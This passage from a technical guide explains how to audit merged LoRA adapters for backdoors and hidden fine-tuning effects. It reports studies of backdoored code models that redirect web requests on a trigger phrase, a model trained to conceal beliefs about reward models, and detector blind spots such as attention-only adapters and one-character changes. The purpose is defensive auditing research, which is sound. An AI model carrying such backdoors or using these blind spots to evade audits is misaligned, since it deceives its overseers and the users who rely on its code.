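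WeightWatch can't flag a trigger until someone uses it, so it is better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to auditing one before release. For a pre-release audit, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and looked at the ones that produced the most extreme values along each direction. Several directions in Qwen 2.5 7B involved emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its replies, compared with 26% for OLMo 7B and 6% for Llama 3.1 8B.

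The same audit also missed political content, which made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data but appeared in none of the summaries of OLMo's directions. Training on a topic doesn't always change a model's behaviour, but an auditor can't treat the topic's absence from the summaries as evidence that nothing changed. The audit also can't find a backdoor unless one of the conversations contains its trigger.

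### Reading activation differences on unrelated text

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can change a model's activations even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, use this to work out what a model was fine-tuned on. They run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and compute the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They then average the differences across the texts to get one vector for each position.

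They interpret the vectors in two ways. The first inserts a vector into the model's activations during a simple prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts, which translates the vector into words. The second, called steering, adds the largest multiple of the vector that keeps the text coherent to the fine-tuned model's activations as it writes. With steering, for example, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes responded to a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe.

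The test covered 33 narrow fine-tunes of seven models, which ranged from 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and others had learned to give bad advice, express a love of cats, or keep a word secret. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the predicted tokens and the steered answers, and could send prompts to both models. Its task was to describe what the training was for. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the general subject.

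| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The differences helped the agent much more than extra prompts did, but it usually found only the subject of the training data, not the details. An auditor who learns that a model was trained on medical text still has to find out whether its medical advice is good.

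The method works much less well on varied training data. Minder and colleagues mixed web text into the training data for false facts. Adding a tenth as much web text as false-fact data weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts, no version of the agent averaged a grade above 2. Broad chat training left little or no trace. They conclude that the traces are probably a kind of overfitting, in which the model becomes biased toward the same subject in every context. In two of three models, removing this bias made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data and better on ordinary text.

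This matters for merged adapters because many people train adapters on varied instructions, and that training may leave no readable trace. Also, none of the 33 fine-tunes had a backdoor with a trigger, and the main results don't separate LoRA from full fine-tuning.

### Ranking the tokens that became more likely

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, skip the activations and compare the logits. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, their method finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most between the base and fine-tuned models. It then counts how often each token made the list. The default is 1,000 texts with 30 positions each, which gives 30,000 lists. In code, with both models and the tokenizer loaded:

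```python
counts = torch.zeros(base_model.config.vocab_size, dtype=torch.long)
for text in texts:                     # 1,000 ordinary passages
    ids = tokenizer(text, return_tensors="pt", truncation=True, max_length=30)
    with torch.no_grad():
        gain = merged_model(**ids).logits - base_model(**ids).logits
    top = gain[0].topk(100).indices.flatten()
    counts += torch.bincount(top, minlength=len(counts))

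for i in counts.topk(100).indices.tolist():
    print(repr(tokenizer.decode([i])), counts[i].item())
```

Diff Mining needs only the models' output scores, and it can detect tokens that became more likely but are still too unlikely to appear in an answer. Kocher and colleagues compared it with activation differences on Qwen3 1.7B models that had learned the false baking facts. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led to better descriptions from the agent at every mixture of baking and unrelated text they tried, including one with twice as much unrelated text as baking text.

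Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a harder case, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 odd beliefs about AI reward models and to hide those beliefs. Reward models are the systems that score a model's answers during training. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate makes no sense. The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and "atomic", and Kocher's team linked tokens to at least a third of the beliefs.

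This is less than finding a third of the beliefs, because Kocher and colleagues already had the list and some of the matches are loose. One loose match is between "math" and the belief that reward models like answers that reassure the user that maths can be difficult. An auditor without the list would learn that chocolate deserves attention, but would have to question the model to find out why.

The method's results also depend on the text it is run on. On multilingual text it surfaced words for colours, which matched a belief about Spanish answers, and on school mathematics problems it surfaced "odds", which matched a belief about probabilities. It therefore makes sense to run the method on both ordinary web text and text from the model's intended uses.

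The lists can also be sorted into topics. Non-negative matrix factorisation, or NMF, approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller ones:

M ≈ WH

Here each row of M holds the largest score increases at one position in the text. Each row of H is a topic, a group of tokens whose scores tend to rise together, and W (not a weight matrix) gives the strength of each topic at each position. Kocher and colleagues applied this method to a model that had learned false facts about both baking and comments in Python code. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents.

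### Giving a language model a summary of the weight change

The methods described so far all require running the model. Bulut tested whether a language model could find a backdoor from a one-page summary of the weight difference. The backdoored models wrote code for web requests. When the prompt contained a secret phrase, they changed the address in the code, so a request meant for billing.northwind.test went to billing.northwind.invalid.

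A script writes the page as two tables that express changes in the weights as words. For the first, it takes the 16 strongest directions of the change in each matrix that writes a layer's output and finds the vocabulary tokens that line up best with them. The second table covers only the feed-forward part of the last layer. The script feeds in the embedding of each token that appears in a set of example answers, once with the old weights and once with the new, and lists the five tokens whose scores rose most. For one backdoored model, a row showed that "invalid" had the largest rise for the input token "test". In both tables, the script also compares the changes with those in clean fine-tunes that the auditor has made.

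The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, received this page, six example tasks, and a short brief describing what the fine-tuning should change. It estimated the probability that the fine-tuned model did something security-relevant outside the brief, and Bulut counted any estimate above 50% as a flag.

Among fully fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 270M, the reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the change in all 40. It flagged none of the 80 clean models trained on matching data. In a separate, larger set, it flagged 7 of 320 clean models, so 2.2% is a better estimate of the false-alarm rate. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the address change, and only one when the brief allowed the change.

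The method is much less reliable on backdoors unlike the one that Bulut had in mind when designing the page:

| Hidden change to the code | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Address moved to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Address moved to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request sent to another address | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the address changed | 0 of 12 |
| Two harmful changes proposed by another AI model | 2 of 16 |

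It isn't clear how much the language model contributes. A simple script that looked for new words in web addresses also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models from the same pages, but it wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. The reviewer's overall advantage over the script was not statistically significant.

### Why the reviewer missed every LoRA backdoor

The same reviewer flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from the weight page. It flagged 41 of them when given a page based on the models' outputs instead, which shows that the adapters did have working backdoors. Bulut made the output page by running the base and fine-tuned models on the six example tasks with the correct answers filled in. The page listed tokens that fine-tuning made at least twice as likely in three or more tasks, ranked partly by how few of 31 clean fine-tunes showed the same change. Testing a model took twelve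 passes and didn't require the trigger, because the backdoor made "invalid" more likely even in ordinary requests. With this page, the reviewer also flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and one of 48 clean adapters.

This is largely because the weight page examined the wrong matrices. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, so the feed-forward part of the last layer was the same as in the base model, and the second table was empty. Half of the adapters changed only the query and value matrices. The page doesn't cover query changes, and it shows value changes only through their effect on each attention head's output. The first table listed a form of "invalid" for only 7 of the 48 adapters, and the reviewer didn't flag those either.

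Another, more fundamental reason is probably that a change to attention affects which information reaches the later layers. Those layers can turn that information into the word "invalid" using weights that haven't changed, so the changed weights don't have to point towards that word.

The trained detectors discussed earlier, some of which separated clean and backdoored adapters almost perfectly from their weights, have an easier task than Bulut's reviewer. They learn from hundreds of labelled adapters and can use any statistical difference between the two groups. The reviewer has no backdoored examples and needs a row that shows the harmful word. The weights can therefore contain enough information for a detector even when the page shows the reviewer nothing useful. Bulut limits the result to one page design and two LoRA configurations and does not extend it to reading adapters from weights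 in general.

The detectors' results may not carry over to merged models, though. An auditor could calculate the same statistics from the difference between the merged and base weights, but if that difference combines several adapters, its norms and singular values may be unlike any in the detector's training set.

### Differences that combine several adapters

None of these four studies tested a merge of several LoRA adapters, so how well the methods would work on one is partly guesswork.

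WeightWatch would monitor the directions of the total update, which may not match those of any one adapter. A large adapter could also take up all 20 monitored directions and leave a small one unmonitored. Three rank-16 adapters can produce 48 directions, so it makes sense to monitor every direction that stands out above the rounding noise. Doubling the number of monitored directions doubles the upper limit on false alarms, unless the auditor collects twice as many ordinary conversations.

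Activation differences would give a single set of vectors for the whole merge, and the adapter with the narrowest training data might dominate them. Minder and colleagues found something similar when they compared fine-tuned chat models with the versions from before chat training, so that the difference included both the chat training and the narrow fine-tuning. The agent still identified the narrow subject about as well as when the difference included only the narrow fine-tuning. An auditor might therefore find a harmless adapter trained on recipes and miss a more general one.

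NMF looks like the most promising way to separate the adapters' effects, since it has already separated two subjects in one model. But that model came from a single fine-tune, and we can't infer the number of adapters from the number of topics. The topic of capital letters came from the same documents as the other two topics, and the word "Cake" appeared in all three. Two adapters could also produce one topic if they taught the model the same thing.

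The brief for the language-model reviewer would have to cover the intended effects of every adapter. The clean fine-tunes used for comparison should probably be merges too, because otherwise ordinary side effects of merging might look suspicious.

### The order in which to run them

The cheapest checks also help to decide which of the others are worth running:

1. Subtract the base and list the changed matrices. If the norms suggest the wrong base, stop and find the right one, because every later comparison depends on it.
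2. Run Diff Mining on ordinary text, then on text from the model's intended uses. Kocher and colleagues recommend it as one of the first steps in any audit. If the list covers several subjects, try NMF.
3. Compare the two models' outputs on a few realistic tasks with known correct answers. This is the best-supported check here for LoRA backdoors, although the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of backdoor.
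4. Read the activation differences if the tokens point to a subject but not to a behaviour. The steered answers can suggest what to ask the model next.
5. Use the weight page only if the feed-forward matrices changed, especially those in the last layer. It also requires the auditor to train dozens of clean models for comparison, so it costs more than the output comparison.
6. If the model goes into use, monitor it with WeightWatch, which may catch a trigger that none of the test inputs contained.

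## Working out which adapters were used and which one causes a behaviour

Many different sets of adapters can produce the same weight difference, but an auditor who has candidate adapters can test them against it. The strongest test is to repeat the merge and check whether it produces the same weights. If the recipe is unknown, the auditor can estimate how much of each candidate the weight difference contains. Neither test shows which adapter causes a behaviour, so to find that out the auditor has to rebuild the merge without each adapter in turn and run the resulting models.

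### Repeating the merge exactly

To reproduce a merge exactly, an auditor needs the base model, the adapters and the recipe, which consists of the coefficients, the combination type and the order of the merges. The auditor runs the merge again, saves the result in the same storage format and compares the weights. Comparing file hashes is too strict because they can differ even when the weights are identical. Each file in the usual safetensors format starts with a header that lists its tensors and their positions, and two programs can divide the same weights among files differently.

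The script below compares the weights themselves, in the format in which they were saved. It assumes that all three models have tensors with the same names and shapes.

```python
def load(path):
    return AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(path, dtype="auto").state_dict()

base, merged, rebuilt = map(load, ["path/to/base", "path/to/merged", "path/to/rebuilt"])
changed = wrong = 0
for name, V in merged.items():
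    assert V.dtype == rebuilt[name].dtype, name
    changed += (V != base[name]).sum().item()
    wrong += (V != rebuilt[name]).sum().item()
print(f"{changed:,} weights differ from the base, {wrong:,} from the rebuilt model")
```

A match is stronger evidence when the merge changed more weights. If a merge leaves a matrix unchanged, a rebuild with any sufficiently small adapter will match it, and so will the base model. This happened with the four-bit matrices in Sandha and colleagues' test merge. In their BF16 release, 2.6% of the 5.09 billion adapted weights changed, or about 130 million. An unrelated adapter has no realistic chance of reproducing all of those changes.

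A match proves that these adapters and this recipe can produce the file, but not that nobody used anything else. Doubling an adapter's B and halving its A gives exactly the same bits, because floating-point numbers can be multiplied and divided by two without rounding. An additional adapter too small to change any weight would also leave no trace.

### What breaks a match

A failed match doesn't rule out an adapter, because a single wrong setting, such as the PEFT version, can change many weights. In July 2024, *Cast to fp32 if using bf16 weights on cpu during merge_and_unload* (snarayan21, 2024) changed how PEFT merges BF16 weights on a CPU. PEFT now calculates the merge in FP32 and converts the result back to BF16. The change was meant to increase speed (a test merge took 8.8 seconds in BF16 and 0.14 seconds in FP32), but it also affects rounding. For example, an update slightly larger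 than half a rounding step can become exactly half a step in BF16, which may leave the weight unchanged. The change applies only to CPUs, so a GPU merge with the same version can round differently.

Another change that month, snarayan21's switch to in-place addition to save memory, can prevent a match. If the base is in BF16 and the adapter in FP32, as in the forum thread *Model merging leads to different output*, PyTorch's ordinary addition creates an FP32 matrix, while in-place addition keeps BF16. PEFT versions from before and after the change could therefore save the same merge in different formats.

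Differences between PEFT versions are a larger problem for DARE merges. *DARE random pruning bug*, another thread on Hugging Face's forum, quotes PEFT code that computes the rescaled matrix but returns the matrix from before rescaling. At a density of 0.5, an adapter pruned by that code has on average half its intended strength. The thread also describes two other suspected faults, but these come from confusing the fraction of entries that PEFT keeps with the fraction that the original DARE code drops. Running `combine("dare_linear_svd", density=0.5, svd_rank=2)` a few times with the test script from the section on combining adapters shows whether an installed version has the bug. The diagonal entries should be 0 or 2. If they are 0 or 1, the rescaling is missing.

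Reproducing a DARE merge also requires the same random seed, with no extra random numbers drawn between setting it and merging. However, PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that the same seed can give different results on a CPU and a GPU, and does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms. If nobody recorded the seed, the auditor will probably have to rely on fitting.

The order of merging can also matter, though usually for few weights. BF16 values between 0.5 and 1 are evenly spaced, so the order rarely makes a difference there, but the spacing doubles at 1. Suppose a weight is 0.9961 and two adapters add 0.003 and 0.005. Adding 0.003 first gives 1.0, and then adding 0.005 gives 1.0078. In the reverse order, the first addition gives 1.0 and the second leaves it unchanged. Combining the adapters before merging them, instead of merging them one at a time, can change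 many more weights.

For the combination types that use an SVD, Hugging Face also documents three SVD routines to choose from on NVIDIA GPUs, and their results may differ in the last digits. An adapter's configuration has fields for the PEFT version and the base model's revision. These fields are a sensible place to start, but the merge may have happened later, with newer software.

A near match is still useful. If most of the changed weights agree and the rest are one rounding step away, the adapters are probably right and some detail of the software is wrong. With the wrong adapters, most of the changed weights would disagree.

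### Fitting the weight difference to the candidates

Without the recipe, the auditor can look for the mixture of candidates that comes closest to the weight difference. Call the difference D and the two candidates' updates X₁ and X₂. The aim is to find coefficients α and β that minimise

‖D − αX₁ − βX₂‖²

Write ⟨X, Y⟩ for the inner product of two matrices, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to α and β are both zero, which gives two equations:

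α⟨X₁, X₁⟩ + β⟨X₁, X₂⟩ = ⟨X₁, D⟩

α⟨X₁, X₂⟩ + β⟨X₂, X₂⟩ = ⟨X₂, D⟩

Solving them gives

α = (⟨X₂, X₂⟩⟨X₁, D⟩ − ⟨X₁, X₂⟩⟨X₂, D⟩) / Δ

β = (⟨X₁, X₁⟩⟨X₂, D⟩ − ⟨X₁, X₂⟩⟨X₁, D⟩) / Δ

where Δ = ⟨X₁, X₁⟩⟨X₂, X₂⟩ − ⟨X₁, X₂⟩².

This method works on the pair of adapters that the SVD failed to separate earlier. X₁ has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), X₂ has (1, 1) and (1, 1), and their sum D has (2, 1) and (1, 1). The inner products are ⟨X₁, X₁⟩ = 1, ⟨X₂, X₂⟩ = 4, ⟨X₁, X₂⟩ = 1, ⟨X₁, D⟩ = 2 and ⟨X₂, D⟩ = 5, so Δ = 3. Then α = (8 − 5)/3 = 1 and β = (5 − 2)/3 = 1, which are the correct coefficients.

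The auditor has to fit the coefficients of all the candidate adapters jointly. If the list contains only the first adapter, its best-fit coefficient is 2/1 = 2, because the fit attributes part of the missing adapter's contribution to it.

The function below fits any number of candidates over all the matrices at once. PEFT's `get_delta_weight` supplies each layer's update.

```python
def fit(diff, updates):     # diff, and each item of updates: {layer name: FP32 matrix}
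    n = len(updates)
    G = torch.zeros(n, n, dtype=torch.float64)
    b = torch.zeros(n, dtype=torch.float64)
    total = 0.0
    for name, D in diff.items():
        X = [u.get(name, torch.zeros_like(D)) for u in updates]
        total += (D * D).sum().item()
        for i in range(n):
            b[i] += (X[i] * D).sum().item()
            for j in range(n):
                G[i, j] += (X[i] * X[j]).sum().item()
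    coef = torch.linalg.solve(G, b)
    return coef, (coef @ b).item() / total      # coefficients, share explained
```

The second result is the share of D's squared norm that the mixture explains. If D is an exact sum of the candidates, this share should be close to 100% before rounding.

The auditor can also use the coefficients to infer some of the merge settings. Adapters merged in turn at full strength should each have a coefficient of 1. A coefficient of 4 for an adapter with rank 16 and alpha 16 suggests that the merge used rsLoRA scaling and the auditor used ordinary LoRA scaling. The auditor can test for a `linear` merge by adding the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ to the list of candidates. With scalings of 1 and coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3, each cross term should have a coefficient of √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.46, after a `linear` merge and about 0 after a `cat` merge.

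A partial fit isn't good evidence of a merge. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) tried to rebuild an adapter trained on two tasks from two others, one trained on each task. All three were activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's internal activations. The best mixture of the single-task adapters explained 37% of the two-task adapter's update on Qwen3 8B and 30% on Gemma 2 9B. Giving every matrix its own pair of coefficients raised this only to 40% and 33%. The two-task adapter wasn't made by merging, so shared training tasks can be enough to produce a fit of this size.

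#### Candidates that resemble each other

The fit becomes unstable when two candidates are similar. Let ρ be the cosine similarity between their updates. If each entry of D also contains independent random noise with variance σ², the variance of α is

σ² / (‖X₁‖²(1 − ρ²))

For orthogonal updates, ρ is 0 and the last factor is 1. At ρ = 0.987, 1 − ρ² is about 0.0258, so the variance is about 39 times as large and the typical error about six times as large.

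The errors in the estimated coefficients α and β mostly cancel, so their sum stays accurate even when the individual values are inaccurate. An auditor may therefore be able to tell that the coefficients of two versions of the same adapter add up to 1, but not which version was merged.

#### How rounding shrinks the coefficients

For a single candidate X, the formula reduces to

α = ⟨X, D⟩ / ⟨X, X⟩ = (‖D‖ / ‖X‖) × cosine(X, D)

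The ratio of norms is the retained fraction κ. In Sandha and colleagues' BF16 merge, κ was 0.341 and the cosine was about 0.26, so α is about 0.09. The researchers had merged the adapter at full strength, but an auditor could easily mistake this α for a merge at 9% strength, or for noise. In the FP8 matrices of the compressed release, α is only 0.01 to 0.02.

The share explained by one candidate is the square of the cosine, about 7% here. This real merge therefore fits much worse than the jointly trained oracle, which was not a merge, so no fixed cutoff for the share explained can distinguish merges from non-merges.

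To interpret a small coefficient, the auditor can simulate a full-strength merge by adding the candidate's update to the base and rounding the result to the storage format, then run the fit on it. If the real file and the simulation both give 0.09, that coefficient is what a full-strength merge should produce. For ordinary adapters with larger updates, the coefficient should be close to 1.

### Recovering recipes with modelDNA

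The most detailed evidence that fitting works on real merges comes from modelDNA, a tool Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026. They tested it on merges of whole fine-tuned models rather than LoRA adapters, but the regression is the same.

#### Sampled fingerprints

modelDNA doesn't download the whole model. From each weight matrix, it reads 32 blocks of 16,384 neighbouring weights, which is about 3% of a 4096 × 4096 matrix. The positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool samples the same positions in any two models of the same shape. For a model with seven billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB, which takes around two minutes.

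If a merged matrix is a weighted sum of other matrices, each weight sampled from it is the same weighted sum of the corresponding weights in those matrices. An auditor can therefore estimate the mixture from the fingerprints alone.

#### The sum-to-one constraint

Fitting whole models directly works badly because fine-tunes of one base are almost identical. Their cosine similarity is typically at least 0.99, which by the formula above inflates the variance by a factor of at least 50. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by requiring the coefficients to add up to 1. The coefficients of a weighted average already do, as do those of a merge that adds updates to a base, if the base counts as one of the models.

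With x₀ as the base, x₁, x₂ and so on as the candidates, and y as the merged model, the constraint turns the fit into

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

An auditor who subtracts the base weights from a model with merged LoRA adapters is left with only the fine-tuning changes, which are usually much less alike than the full weights.

#### The residual test

Almost any mixture of related models looks similar to the merged one, so modelDNA uses a stricter test before it reports a merge. It calculates the fraction of the best single candidate's error that the mixture removes. An exact merge scores near 1, and a merge followed by more fine-tuning scores about 0.4. A separate fine-tune related to one of the candidates still scores about 0.25, even though it isn't a merge, because adding another candidate always reduces the error a little. modelDNA therefore reports a merge only at 0.30 or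 above.

#### Three published merges

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the fit on merges whose creators had published the recipes. One of these, NeuralPipe-7B-slerp, combines two fine-tunes of Mistral 7B by slerp, which interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line. The two methods give practically the same result when the models are this similar. The recipe varied the proportions by layer, with one curve for the attention matrices and another for the feed-forward ones. The recovered attention curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the published one and was never off by more than 0.048. The feed-forward curve had a correlation of 0.970, and its one visible error was in the first layer, where the two parents are almost identical and the proportions can't be identified.

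The single pair of coefficients estimated for the whole model was 0.644 and 0.356. This mixture removed 78% of the error left by the best single parent, so modelDNA reported a merge. The remaining error probably arose because one pair of coefficients can't describe proportions that vary by layer.

Monarch-7B is a harder case. Its author merged three related models by DARE-TIES at a density of 0.6:

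| Parent | Published coefficient | Recovered coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

The largest error is 0.011, even though the changes in two of the parents have a correlation of 0.987. The 39-fold inflation did little harm here because the fit averages the noise over very many sampled weights. Averaging wouldn't help against an error with a consistent direction, such as one caused by further fine-tuning after the merge.

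Although the coefficients were right, modelDNA labelled the result ambiguous instead of reporting a merge. DARE's random pruning adds noise about as large as the fine-tuning changes, so the mixture removed only 21.9% of the error. This is below the residual test's 30% threshold and even below the typical score of a model that isn't a merge.

The last case shows that coefficients can mislead when the list of candidates is incomplete. AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch-7B. With Monarch and two decoys as candidates, the fit gave Monarch a coefficient of 1.000, and modelDNA correctly reported a single parent. When the list contained more distant ancestors but not Monarch, one of them received a coefficient of 0.44. The score was too low for modelDNA to report a merge, but someone who looked only at the coefficients could mistake them for a merge recipe.

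For merged LoRA adapters, an auditor with the base and the adapter files can fit every weight without needing the samples. modelDNA's results are still a useful guide to how such fits succeed and fail, but its tests don't cover updates so small that rounding erases most of them.

### Removing one adapter at a time

To find out which adapter causes a behaviour, the auditor rebuilds the merge without each one and repeats the behaviour test. Take an invented case with two adapters, A and B, and a test that measures how often the model gives a certain harmful answer:

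| Adapters in the merge | Rate of harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2% |
| A only | 5% |
| B only | 4% |
| A and B | 60% |

An adapter's leave-one-out effect is how far the rate falls when the auditor removes that adapter from the full merge. Removing A lowers the rate from 60% to 4%, an effect of 56 percentage points. Removing B lowers it to 5%, an effect of 55 points.

Removing either adapter solves almost the whole problem, but the leave-one-out effects can't be used to work out how much of the rise each adapter caused. They add up to 111 points, while the merge raised the rate by only 58. A alone adds 3 points to the base rate and B alone adds 2, so the other 53 points appear only when both are present, and each leave-one-out effect counts them in full.

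#### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the 58 points without counting any of them twice. It adds the adapters one at a time, records how much each raises the rate, and averages over every possible order:

| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 3 | 55 |
| B, then A | 56 | 2 |
| Average | 29.5 | 28.5 |

The two shares add up to 58. For n adapters, the share of adapter i is

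φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other adapters, |S| is the number of adapters in S, and v is the rate measured for a merge. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the adapters in S come before i.

*Compositional RL* (2026) uses the same formula to divide credit among language models that work together. Only this formula satisfies all four conditions listed in the paper: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable members get equal shares, a member that never changes the result gets nothing, and when two games are combined, each member's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games.

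A Shapley share divides responsibility for a behaviour between adapters. It doesn't predict the effect of removing one, and no rebuild in the example lowers the rate by 29.5 points. Leave-one-out effects are more useful for deciding which adapter to drop, while Shapley shares may suit someone who has to divide responsibility between two suppliers. In this example, the 53-point interaction is more informative than either measure.

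Leave-one-out effects and Shapley shares differ most when adapters duplicate each other. Suppose the rate of the behaviour is 60% with A alone, with B alone and with both together. Removing either adapter from the pair leaves the rate unchanged, so both leave-one-out effects are zero, although each adapter is enough to cause the behaviour. The Shapley shares are 29 points each.

#### What the tests cost

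Leave-one-out requires the full merge plus one rebuild per adapter. Exact Shapley shares require a model for every combination of adapters, which is 2ⁿ models for n adapters. That means 16 models for four adapters, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The auditor can instead estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which the adapters could be added. With ten adapters, 20 orders require at most 182 models.

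Each model also needs enough test prompts. With 100 prompts per model, the 3-point difference between A's 5% and the base model's 2% has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so it could easily be chance. With 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error is about 0.8 points.

Once a rebuild points to one adapter, the auditor can test parts of it by leaving out individual matrices. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) ranks an adapter's matrices by attribution scores, which estimate how much each one contributes to a behaviour. Because these scores don't establish cause, the paper then sets all but the highest-ranked matrices to zero and measures how much of the behaviour remains. In an audit, such scores could reduce the number of rebuilds, but the auditor should still confirm the result with a rebuild.

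#### How realistic the invented case is

A behaviour that is weak in each adapter does not always become strong in the merge. Zhou and Rodolà tested for this by having their activation oracles extract a secret word that another model had learned to hide, a task none of the oracles had trained on. The two single-task oracles scored at most 9.5%, and merges of them scored between 6.2% and 12.6%, well below the jointly trained oracle's 23.7%. This test covers only one ability in one kind of adapter, so it doesn't rule out harmful combinations elsewhere, especially ones that someone designs.

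Their other experiments show that testing adapters only on their own can be misleading. They used adapters trained on bad medical or risky financial advice. These adapters also made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Merging the medical and financial adapters in equal parts kept 95% of this misbehaviour on Qwen2.5 14B, while merging the medical adapter with a harmless one in equal parts kept about 1%. An adapter's effect can therefore depend heavily on what else is in the merge. Removing a harmless adapter can even increase this misbehaviour, which gives that adapter a negative leave-one-out effect.

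When the mixture was 60% medical adapter and 40% harmless adapter, the Qwen model kept 10% of the broader misbehaviour but 37% of the bad medical advice. Testing only general questions could miss most of the remaining harm, so the auditor should also test each adapter's own subject.

The auditor also has to decide whether to change the coefficients of the remaining adapters. If the merge used two adapters at 0.5 each, removing one leaves the other at 0.5. Raising it to 1 would instead test how that adapter behaves at full strength, which can bring back a behaviour that was too weak to appear in the merge.

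#### Why rebuilding is better than subtracting

Subtracting an adapter's update from the merged checkpoint can give different weights from rebuilding the merge without that adapter, because the checkpoint stores rounded totals. In exact arithmetic, the two methods would give the same result for an ordinary sum. Suppose a BF16 weight is 0.75, adapters A and B each add 0.001, and the merge adds the two updates together before rounding. The saved weight is 0.7539. Subtracting A gives 0.7529, which rounds back to 0.7539, whereas rebuilding with B alone gives 0.75. A test on the subtracted model could therefore wrongly rule out A as the cause of a behaviour.

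Keeping the result in FP32 doesn't solve the problem. With the retained fraction and cosine from Sandha and colleagues' BF16 merge, subtracting the full update in FP32 would leave a difference from the base of

√(0.341² + 1 − 2 × 0.341 × 0.26) ≈ 0.97

times the size of the update. The model would end up almost three times as far from the base as it was before the subtraction, because most of what the auditor subtracted was never in the file. For a single adapter, rounding the result back to BF16 usually cancels this error, but with several adapters it may not.

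Subtracting an adapter also gives the wrong result for merge methods in which the adapters affect each other. In the earlier TIES example, three adapters had the values 0.6, −0.2 and −0.3 at one position, and the merge kept 0.6. Subtracting the first adapter leaves 0, but rebuilding the merge without it gives −0.25, because the other two adapters then determine the sign.

### When the base model is unknown

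All of these procedures need the base model, but a merged model's page may not name it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an earlier finding that more than 60% of models on the Hugging Face Hub have no documented parent. Lineage identification compares the merged weights with those of known models to find the likely base.

The base model of an ordinary merge is usually easy to identify, because the merged weights remain very close to it. Even a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original in modelDNA's samples, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. modelDNA combines this comparison with three others to rank the possible parents. In a test on 13 real models, it ranked the right parent first every time. The true parents all scored at least 0.94, and none of the 107 wrong pairings scored above 0.66.

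Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a simpler signal that also works on models of different sizes. For each kind of matrix, they calculate the Frobenius norm in every layer, which gives a curve from the first layer to the last. They then correlate the two models' curves, first stretching them to the same length if the models have different numbers of layers. Across more than 110 pairs, models with the same base scored highest, models from the same series but of different sizes came next, and independently trained models scored lowest. Three earlier methods also gave high scores to models with the same base, but none clearly separated the other two groups. The improvement is therefore mostly in telling those two groups apart, which matters less to someone auditing a merge.

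Close versions of one base are harder for an auditor to tell apart. Bin Adil and Aamir did not include wrong parents from the right family in their 107 pairings, and they report that a fine-tune can match both Mistral 7B v0.1 and v0.3 too closely to identify which is its parent. Subtracting each candidate base from the merged weights can settle this, because after an ordinary LoRA merge, normally only the correct base leaves a low-rank difference.

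Lineage tools have other limits. A model trained only on another model's outputs has no weight similarity to that model. Someone can hide a copy by reordering or rotating its internal dimensions, which defeats three of modelDNA's four comparisons. The tool also found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. It can identify only bases in its reference database, which held 37 models in July 2026, so a merge into a private base would have no match.

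## Records that make a merge auditable later

The person who runs a DARE merge knows its random seed and coefficients, and can save them in a text file of a few kilobytes along with everything else an audit needs. An auditor who has only the checkpoint can't recover the seed and can usually only estimate the coefficients.

### What to record

| Field | Audit question it answers |
|---|---|
| Base model: repository, revision and hashes | Which weights should the auditor subtract? |
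| Adapters: files, hashes and configurations | What did each adapter change, and is a candidate the file that went in? |
| Combination type, coefficients, density and other options | How did the separate updates become one? |
| Random seed | Can anyone repeat a DARE merge? |
| Merge order | In what order did the rounding happen? |
| Precision and device during the merge, and storage format | Is a small mismatch only a rounding difference? |
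| Library versions | Which code should a rerun use? |
| Hash of the merged weights | Does this record belong to this checkpoint? |
| Scores for the base, each adapter alone and the merged model | Did a problem come from the base, an adapter or the merge? |

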